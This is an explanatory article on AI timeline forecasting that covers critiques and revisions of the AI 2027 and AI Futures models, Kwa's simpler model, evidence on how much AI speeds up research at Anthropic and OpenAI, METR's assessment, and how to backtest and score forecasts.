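The scenario's date came from an earlier estimate, not from these calculations. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that 2027 was roughly lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The team produced the timelines forecast later, mainly to explain its reasoning, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The forecast is therefore evidence that 2027 was compatible with the team's assumptions, but the scenario adds no support to the forecast.

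### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the forecast's code. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), he objected most strongly to the faster-than-exponential curve. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *α*, the horizon after *t* months is:

> *H* = *H*₀ × (1 − *αt*/*T*)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *α*))

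*H*₀ is the starting horizon. With *T* at 4.5 months and *α* at 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. The horizon reaches 38 hours after two years and five work-years after three years. At 45 months (*T*/*α*), the term in brackets is zero and the horizon is infinite. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

The date when the curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user reduced that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still put the most likely date for a superhuman coder in 2026. The change adds 36 doublings but delays Lifland's ten-year threshold by only eight months, because the last doublings on this curve take almost no time.

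Lifland and his co-authors replied that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. In their view, the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, and a system with a horizon of nanoseconds would be much earlier on the curve. This answers the nanosecond example, but it means that the two inputs cannot vary separately, and the published simulation let them do so.

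They also defended the shape of the curve, arguing that time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially if developers can use finite compute to build an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length. Such an AI would have no finite time horizon. They also argued that skills such as planning carry over from shorter projects to longer ones. titotal was sceptical, partly because there are fewer examples of long projects to train on.

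Even if the argument about infinite horizons is correct, it doesn't establish when growth starts to accelerate or by how much. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going from a one-month horizon to two months takes 63% as long as going from one day to two. Lifland and Jurkovic had no measurement of this speedup, and they treated the 10% as certain. Lifland added uncertainty about it in May 2025 and later said that he and his colleagues should have given faster-than-exponential growth a higher probability than the original 45%.

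On several other points the authors conceded mistakes:

| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| Run backwards, the model implies that AI used to slow down research | Correct, and due to a programming error. Fixing it delays the median by nine months |
| A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model | Correct. The authors also found an error in the graph's own formula |
| The RE-Bench curve serves little purpose | Mostly correct. The later model leaves it out |

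The programming error overstated how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress before the milestone. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to multiply the speed of algorithmic progress by 8.5, compared with 1.1 in 2025. Halfway there, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. The code interpolated the whole multiplier on a logarithmic scale, when it should have interpolated only the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, and then added 1.

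Lifland had already made other changes in May, several in response to the critic Peter Johnson. The largest allowed for diminishing returns to research, and it delayed the time-horizon method's forecast by 13 months and the RE-Bench method's by eight. After all the corrections, the time-horizon method's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland's overall median had been 2030 from the start because he distrusted the model.

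titotal's broader complaint is that nobody should base decisions on a model without strong theoretical or empirical support. The authors answered that the alternative is intuition alone, which is worse. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to how closely people think a model has to match past data, and considers titotal too strict in places. But the backward run is a reasonable test by any standard, since it revealed an error worth nine months. The authors had not tried it before publication, and admitted that the corrected model's good fit to past time horizons was partly luck.

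### The AI Futures Model

The model that replaced this forecast in December 2025 has 33 parameters. It simulates AI development year by year and divides research into coding and research taste, which is the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from their results. In the simulation, AI automates coding first.

In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute. An ordinary logistic curve never reaches 100%, so AI would never do all the coding. The model's curve therefore levels off at 105%, and it crosses 100% where an ordinary curve would be at 95%. With a ceiling of 101%, it would cross where an ordinary curve would be at 99%, and the distance from the halfway point to the crossing, measured in powers of ten of effective compute, would be about 50% greater. Nobody can observe the ceiling, because it exists only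 to make the curve cross 100%.

Automating coding has a limited effect in the model because researchers also need compute to run experiments. If AI writes the code for ten times as many experiments but the company can run only twice as many, most of the code is never used. Research taste, the ability to choose better experiments, then matters more. Lifland's central estimate in 2026 was that the best researchers' taste makes their experiments four times as valuable as the median researcher's. An AI that progressed from the median to the top would get about four times as much out of the same number of experiments.

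The model's later milestones depend on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each improvement takes less time than the last. Otherwise, progress may stall until companies obtain more compute. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that this would take less than three years. The AI Futures Project slowed this stage slightly in August 2026 because the original model left out the time needed to train a new AI system with new algorithms.

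The August update also fixed a case of double counting. Suppose AI assistance has raised the growth of effective compute from tenfold to 20-fold a year, and time horizons double three times in that year. The three doublings then correspond to a 20-fold increase in effective compute. The earlier version assumed that AI assistance was still negligible, so it would have attributed them to a tenfold increase. It would then have added the effect of AI assistance and predicted 3.9 doublings a year, faster than the observed three.

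### Three ways to set the threshold

The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. At first, the forecasters chose a time horizon for it and extended METR's trend until AI reached that horizon. The chosen horizon can change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Together with estimates of a faster trend, this moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

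Since August, the AI Futures Project has also used two other methods. One extrapolates coding uplift, which is how much AI increases the productivity of software engineers at AI companies. The forecasters estimate the present uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates the level of effective compute at which AI could replace the engineers.

The third method uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth, but the forecasters expect growth to slow and use a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. They then guess how much the company would earn when it first has an Automated Coder. At sixfold growth, raising that guess from $500 billion to $1 trillion would delay the forecast date by less than five months.

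The forecasters give uplift the most weight. It's clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than how long its time horizon would be or how much revenue its developer would earn. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers. Time horizons, however, are easier to measure than uplift.

The August update made the forecasts slightly earlier. Kokotajlo adopted the model's result almost unchanged. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought his version of the model was overconfident. He lowered the probability that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. By November, the group thought AI research as a whole would likely be automated in 2027.

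### A version with three parameters

The AI Futures Project also published a simple version of the uplift method. It assumes that the extra speed from AI, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19:

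> log₂(19 / 1) = 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months = 21 months

This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | February 2030 |
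| Required uplift 10 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Required uplift 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Required uplift 100 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

The two values for present uplift are Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound and the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's employees. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys, corrected for an unusually capable model. The required uplift of 32 is the median in the full model.

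The doubling time matters most over the long run. Doubling it doubles the wait, whereas doubling the required uplift adds only about five months. Uncertainty about present uplift also matters when uplift is low, because 1.04 and 1.2 look similar but going from one to the other takes more than two doublings of the extra speed. If everyone in a survey overstates the extra speed by the same percentage, the starting level is wrong but the doubling time is not affected.

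The model also helps explain why METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace changed the group's forecast in November. If progress at twice the historical rate halved the time the extra speed takes to double, the wait from August would fall from 21 months to 11 and end in July 2027.

A more basic problem is that even a very large uplift may not make engineers dispensable. One reader of the August update pointed out that a tool can multiply people's output many times and still produce nothing without them. If AI does 95% of the work almost instantly, engineers finish 20 times as fast, but a company without them could not do the other 5%, so it would rather lose the tool. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI can eventually do every coding task, so the uplift it requires depends on the guess about the 105% ceiling. The simple version's figure of 20 depends on the same guess. Kokotajlo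 set it a little below the full model's figure because a company may accept an AI that does some tasks less efficiently than people.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper on time horizons, thought the AI Futures Model was too complex and too sensitive to time horizons. In February 2026 he published an alternative, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations, one for how fast software improves and one for how much of AI research is automated:

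> rate of change of *S* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)
>
> *f* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*v*(ln(*C* × *S*) − ln *E*)))

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | Software efficiency | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| *C* | Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| *L* | Human labour | Doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
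| *f* | Share of research tasks that AI automates | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
| *α* | Returns to labour | 12% to 35% of *α* + *ζ* |
| *ζ* | Returns to compute | *α* + *ζ* is between 0.8 and 1 |
| *β* | How quickly software gets harder to improve | 0.3 to 1 |
| *v* | How quickly automation rises with effective compute | 1/*v* is between 1.5 and 4.2 |
| *E* | Effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks | Follows from the other values |

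The product *C* × *S* is effective compute. The term *L* / (1 − *f*) assumes that people work only on tasks that AI cannot do. If AI does half the tasks, people can put twice as much effort into each remaining task, and if it does 99%, 100 times as much. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the speed of the whole.

Labour has diminishing returns. If *α* is 0.2, a 100-fold increase in effort per task makes research only 2.5 times as productive. With *ζ* at 0.7, the growth in compute produces the same gain in less than a year and a half. Further gains also become harder as software improves. If *β* is 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range, then once software is 100 times as efficient, research has to be 20 times as productive to maintain the same percentage growth.

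The second equation determines the date. Suppose AI automated 37.5% of tasks in January 2026 and effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, which is Kwa's initial rate. If 1/*v* is 1.5, reaching 99% automation takes about 2,000 times as much effective compute, which would be available in early 2029. If 1/*v* is 4.2, it takes two billion times as much, which would be available in mid-2034. In the full simulation, the growth rate changes over time, and the median date for reaching 99% is in 2032.

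Kwa tested how the median changes when he fixes one parameter and lets the others vary. Only *β* and *v* had large effects. Setting *β* to 0.9 delays the median to 2034, and delaying it to 2036 would require 1/*v* to exceed 3.6. Changing labour's share of *α* + *ζ* makes little difference because automation increases labour while companies buy more compute, so research speeds up either way.

He assumed that AI never automates every task, that its research taste does not improve separately from its coding, and that its progress on long tasks doesn't accelerate unless its inputs do. These assumptions tend to delay the predicted date. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

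That conclusion is stronger than the model can support. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it and took its parameter values from other timeline models and from conversations with colleagues. Using a logistic curve also assumes that progress on the last tasks will be as regular as progress on the early ones. On this curve, going from 90% to almost 99% automation takes as much effective compute as going from 50% to 90%, but companies have experience only with the lower part of the curve. One of the AI Futures Model's developers thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that he was personally less certain. He also thought the model probably couldn't be tested on data from before 2026, because AI had automated so little research by then.

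### The parameter that moves the date from 2028 to 2049

Kwa's strongest criticism of the AI Futures Model concerns a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, *d*. Each doubling of the time horizon requires *d* times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before, so doublings are equally hard when *d* is 1 and get easier when it's below 1. The AI 2027 forecast used 0.9, and Lifland's median for the new model was 0.92. According to METR, changing *d* alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

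The effect depends on how far away the threshold is. Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour, its next doubling takes four months, and effective compute grows at a constant rate.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 11 | 44 months | 30 months |
| 10 work-years | 14.3 | 57 months | 35 months |
| 100 work-years | 17.6 | 70 months | 38 months |

With equal steps, a forecaster has to know the required horizon well, because the dates in that column are more than two years apart. The horizon hardly matters if the steps shrink, but the forecast then depends on *d*. Lifland based his estimate of *d* partly on his own sense of how much harder coding projects become as they get longer. METR's measurements cannot replace that judgment, because they stop well short of the work-months and work-years where the curves differ most.

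In the full model the gap is wider because growth is not constant. The AI Futures Project expects compute and human labour to grow more slowly in the 2030s. This slowdown has little effect if the milestone comes first. If equal steps delay the milestone until after the slowdown begins, each further increase in effective compute takes longer, which adds to the delay.

Kwa thinks even rough estimates of uplift make the late end of this range unlikely. AI gave researchers little help before 2025 and noticeably more a year later, so automation must be rising fairly steeply. One of the model's developers doubted that anyone knew past or present uplift well enough to draw this conclusion. The group nevertheless made uplift its main method six months later, so the forecast depended less on *d* and more on estimates that come largely from surveys of AI companies' own staff.

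### Whether the three methods are independent

In August 2026, estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "struck" by this because he had guessed the parameters without working out the results. The agreement made him slightly more confident. Comparing the pace of events with AI 2027 pointed to a date between mid-2027 and early 2028, which he saw as further agreement.

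The measurements come from different sources, so an error in METR's tasks cannot affect a company's accounts, and a survey of engineers may be biased in ways that revenue is not. If the forecast based on time horizons had been 2028 and the one based on revenue 2040, at least one method would have been badly wrong. Their agreement is therefore some evidence against a large error that affects only one of them.

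But the methods have a lot in common. All three use the same forecast of effective compute, so their dates would all be too early if chip production fell behind that forecast. The same few people chose the thresholds, knowing one another's views and their own earlier forecasts. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming those views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. Revenue, uplift and time horizons all rose quickly after 2024 because the same models became better at coding, so the three measures partly record the same development.

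Suppose three forecasting methods each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 12 months, and all share a further error with a standard deviation of 18 months. Each method has a total error of about 21.6 months. Averaging the three reduces this only to 19.3 months, because the shared error does not cancel out. If the errors were fully independent, averaging would reduce it to 12.5 months. Even if all three methods were wrong by three years, they would still tend to agree to within a year or two.

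Something similar happened in 2025 with the two methods behind AI 2027. Both originally made 2027 one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder, and correcting their treatment of diminishing returns moved both forecasts later. Kwa's result is not an independent check on the AI Futures Model either, since he based his model on it and borrowed some of its assumptions. A better check would have separate groups set the thresholds for each method before seeing any dates, and would use more than one forecast of compute. Even then, all the methods would rely on someone's guess about what an Automated Coder would look like.

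## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

In the AI Futures Project's three-parameter model, raising present uplift from 2 to 4 moves the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from May 2028 to September 2027. Published figures for how much AI helped inside Anthropic in 2026 vary much more widely, from about 2 to 12, partly because they measure different things.

A task speed-up compares how long one job takes with and without AI. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output, including work that AI barely helps with. Acceleration is the change in how fast a company's models improve, which also depends on compute. These measures can differ widely. In Kwa's timeline model, labour has an exponent of at most 0.35, so if staff get 12 times as much done, research speeds up by a factor of 2.4 at most. Doubling the pace of research through labour alone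 would require staff to get at least seven times as much done. If AI caused the doubling that METR found at Anthropic, a forecaster who enters it in a model as an uplift of 2 is probably understating how much AI helps the engineers.

From best to worst at isolating the effect of AI, the main kinds of evidence are:

| Evidence | What it measures | Main sources of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | Time saved on particular tasks | Developers withhold tasks, and the tools soon become outdated |
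| Trend in a company's benchmark scores | Acceleration | The choice of tests and baseline period, and causes other than AI |
| Records of tasks given to AI | Success on real work | Staff choose the tasks, and somebody has to estimate their length |
| Amount of code or agent running time | Activity | Activity can grow without results |
| Staff surveys | Perceived help | People misjudge how long the work would have taken |

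### Controlled trials of developers

In July 2025, METR published a randomized trial of AI coding tools, summarized in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task, so the developers could not save it for the tasks that suited it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

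The developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

METR examined 20 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown and concluded that the experiment's design was probably not the main reason. But people who know a codebase well have less to gain from help, and the tools were much weaker than those of late 2026. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much AI speeds up work now. It is more useful as evidence that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them.

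In February 2026, METR reported newer data on software developers as part of its work to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Trials that measure this speedup become harder to run as developers come to depend on AI, because they may refuse to submit tasks they would hate to do without it. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI cuts 50 of them to 15 minutes but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 37.5% of the time. If the developer withholds 40 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 12.5%. Developers who rely on AI most may not join the trial at all, which also makes the measured saving too low.

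### What staff report

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the engineers could fully delegate up to 20% of their work, mainly the tedious parts. The same study found that 27% of the work done with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done (HotNews.ro, *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*).

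These extra tasks make speed a misleading measure. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in half an hour that would have taken two working days by hand. AI made the task 32 times faster, but if the dashboard was worth only an hour of the researcher's time, the gain was half an hour. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as distinct from how much time they saved. This question is better for estimating uplift, though respondents still have to judge the value of their own work.

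Later figures from Anthropic were much higher. Staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had not explained what it asked staff or how long they spent answering. By October, users of the company's best internal model reported an average gain of about twelvefold in informal Slack polls, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains do not produce an equal gain for the company.

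Misjudging time may explain only part of the gap between the polls and the pace of Anthropic's progress. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, the true figure would be about 8, still four times METR's estimate of how much progress accelerated. Diminishing returns to labour could explain most of the rest.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys in May, in a review of the automated research section of the company's February risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. A small sample can miss a minority view. If 14% of all staff believed a model could replace a junior researcher,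 about one in 20 surveys of 20 people would find nobody who thought so.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. Outsiders could not settle the matter because the survey and much of the report's other evidence were not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### Why more code is not as much more research

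Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents must therefore have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no person besides Kwa did.

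The answer depends on how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. One common assumption is:

> research output = code^*s* × other work^(1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If *s* was half, and they do as much other work as before, producing eight times as much code makes them 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. If *s* was a third, they become twice as productive. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same thing, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and the productivity multiplier for *s* = 0.5 falls from 2.8 to 2.

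At the other extreme, every experiment needs a fixed amount of other work that AI cannot speed up. A researcher who spent half their time coding could then at most double the number of experiments, even if coding became instant. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that this researcher would also need at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that other work was not a strict bottleneck, that coding had taken up at least seven-eighths of the time, or that much of the new code adds little. The last explanation is plausible. One commenter said their team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

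Agent running time is an even looser measure of speedup. OpenAI reported that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this is 24.8 hours, summed across agents working in parallel and any agents they start. If ten agents each spend an hour trying to fix the same bug and only one succeeds, the total is ten hours of running time for one fix.

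### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR data on training and compute, results for unreleased models, and interviews with its staff. METR published its findings on 5 November.

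The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In one year Anthropic made about as much progress as in the previous two. METR judged overall that the pace had doubled, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3.

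The interval leaves out some possible sources of error. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may have accelerated less. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the measured baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to 1.6.

The estimate also depends on unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 without the newest of them. Someone looking only at public models could still argue, thezvi writes, that there was a single jump with Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. A lasting change in the rate would bring the timeline forward more each year, rather than once as a single jump would.

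*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged a doubling in the pace of progress likely. The team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were looking for one. Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

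Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was only just below two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Given the uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only if the threshold is exactly two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

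### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that training compute was not growing faster than before. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but calls this number very uncertain. Most of the help comes from people using AI as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

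If training compute's contribution did not change, the rest of the research process must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributes roughly 0.25 of the frontier's yearly rise of 0.55 units to compute and 0.30 to other progress. If the same split applied to Anthropic, a 1.9-fold acceleration would raise the total to 1.05 units a year and the part not due to compute to 0.80, or 2.7 times its earlier rate. If 80% of the increase is credited to AI, AI alone would have raised that part by a factor of 2.3. Models that treat software progress separately from compute need this higher figure.

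Readers can't check the 80% figure because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group might have read it differently. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

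The redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, which is important for extrapolating the faster rate. But its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

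According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out this explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and compute for experiments.

This explanation requires inputs to have grown faster than before, since steady growth would produce steady progress on the index. The evidence from revenue is mixed. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing at a fairly constant tenfold a year. Revenue is only a rough guide to research budgets, which also depend on investors.

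The two explanations overlap because companies buy AI assistance. At October's rate of $2,400 a day, OpenAI's median researcher would use about $600,000 worth of AI in 250 working days. If a company doubles its research budget, spends all the extra money on agents and then makes faster progress, an economist might attribute the gain to spending and METR might attribute it to AI. Both would be right about the past, but their forecasts would differ because gains from buying more assistance shrink when budgets stop growing, while gains from better assistance can continue.

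### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI has published more detail about how well its agents do on work that its researchers give them. Its November data show large gains since March:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as long. One can convert the success rates into time horizons by treating each band as a single length, 2.8 hours for the first and 5.7 hours for the second, and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points.

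| Success required | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon doubled almost as fast as recent benchmark horizons, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Both results come from the same four numbers. The odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. A flatter curve puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon.

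The slower rate is also much less certain, because both 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks in the data. If success on four-to-eight-hour tasks in March had been 15%, the 80% horizon that month would have been 6 minutes, and it would have nearly tripled by October. If success had been 11%, the March horizon would have been 22 minutes, and the calculation would show a decline by October.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

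Naam estimates that agents doing real research succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons calculated from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. The horizon in the AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap between benchmark charts and real research is widening.

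Some of the difference in level comes from how people estimate the length of a task. METR's times come from people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. In METR's comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so the nine-hour benchmark horizon equals between half an hour and just under two hours of a maintainer's time. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know their projects, a gap of 2 to 7 times remains. Part of that gap may be error in the benchmark estimate, since METR's last direct measurement of an 80% horizon was only about three hours.

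Another problem is that some tasks are impossible to complete, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible instructions and the software that agents rely on can fail. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 1, that halves the 80% horizon but shortens the 50% horizon by only a fifth. Naam raised his figure for OpenAI to allow for such failures, and reports that the uncertainty about them does not change his main conclusions. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite when it finds them, so it is safer to compare the two kinds of data using 50% horizons, which faulty tasks affect less.

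The growth rate also depends on which tasks the staff choose to delegate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that between January and August, OpenAI's researchers gave agents more complex and longer-running tasks and used them in more stages of research. Harder tasks can hide an improvement in the agents, even if the tasks take a person no longer than before. Suppose 90% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March were routine and the rest were novel, and agents succeeded at 25% of the routine tasks and 5% of the novel ones. The average success rate would be 23%. By October, agents might succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 22% of novel ones, but if half the tasks were now novel, the average would be 46%, instead of the 65% it would have been with March's mixture.

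Selection can also raise the success rate without any improvement in the agents, because researchers learn what agents are good at and may stop giving them tasks that are likely to fail. The reported shift towards more complex work suggests that the first effect was larger at OpenAI, so its data probably understate progress, but nobody has published a correction. OpenAI could produce one by giving a random sample of tasks from March to every later model.

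Naam's case is therefore stronger on the level of horizons than on their growth rate. An 80% horizon of nine hours on METR's tasks does not mean that a researcher can hand over a day's work and expect it to be finished. AI 2027 recognized that the gap between benchmark tasks and real work could be large and tried to allow for it when setting its thresholds. Whether it allowed for enough depends on how fast real-work horizons grow. Closing a 33-fold gap takes five doublings, which is about two years if horizons double every five months but eight years if they double every 19 months.

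Google has published figures for only one period, so its data cannot help decide between these rates. Anthropic has not published task data as detailed as OpenAI's, and METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so nobody outside the companies can yet compare the acceleration of benchmark scores with success on real research tasks at the same company.

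## Building a backtest and scoring the forecasts

Estimates of uplift vary so widely that the results of a timeline model built on them need checking. In a backtest, a forecaster fits the model only to data from before a cut-off date, then scores its predictions of what happened afterwards. The predicted quantity has to be something people have already measured, such as a time horizon. A backtest can therefore show that a model predicts capability well, but not that the milestone it forecasts will arrive on the predicted date.

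The procedure has seven steps:

1. Freeze the data. Use only figures that were public at the cut-off, in the versions that existed then.
2. Freeze the model. Save its code, its parameters and the rules for choosing data, such as which AI models count as frontier.
3. Choose the quantities to predict, for example the longest time horizon and the highest ECI score a year after the cut-off.
4. Set simple baselines, such as no change and a continuation of the recent growth rate. A complicated model that cannot beat them adds nothing.
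5. Collect a full probability distribution for each quantity as well as a central estimate.
6. Score the distributions with a rule chosen in advance.
7. Repeat the test from several cut-off dates and report every result.

### Scoring rules

A forecaster should get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Plain error fails this test. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely, and reports 70%, will be off by 0.42 on average, but could reduce this to 0.30 by reporting 100%. The Brier score solves the problem by squaring the error:

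> Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The same person now expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Lower scores are better, so this scoring rule rewards honest forecasts.

The logarithmic score depends only on *p*, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

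> logarithmic score = −ln(*p*)

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, another gives it 70%, and it happens.

| | Forecast of 30% | Forecast of 70% |
|---|---|---|
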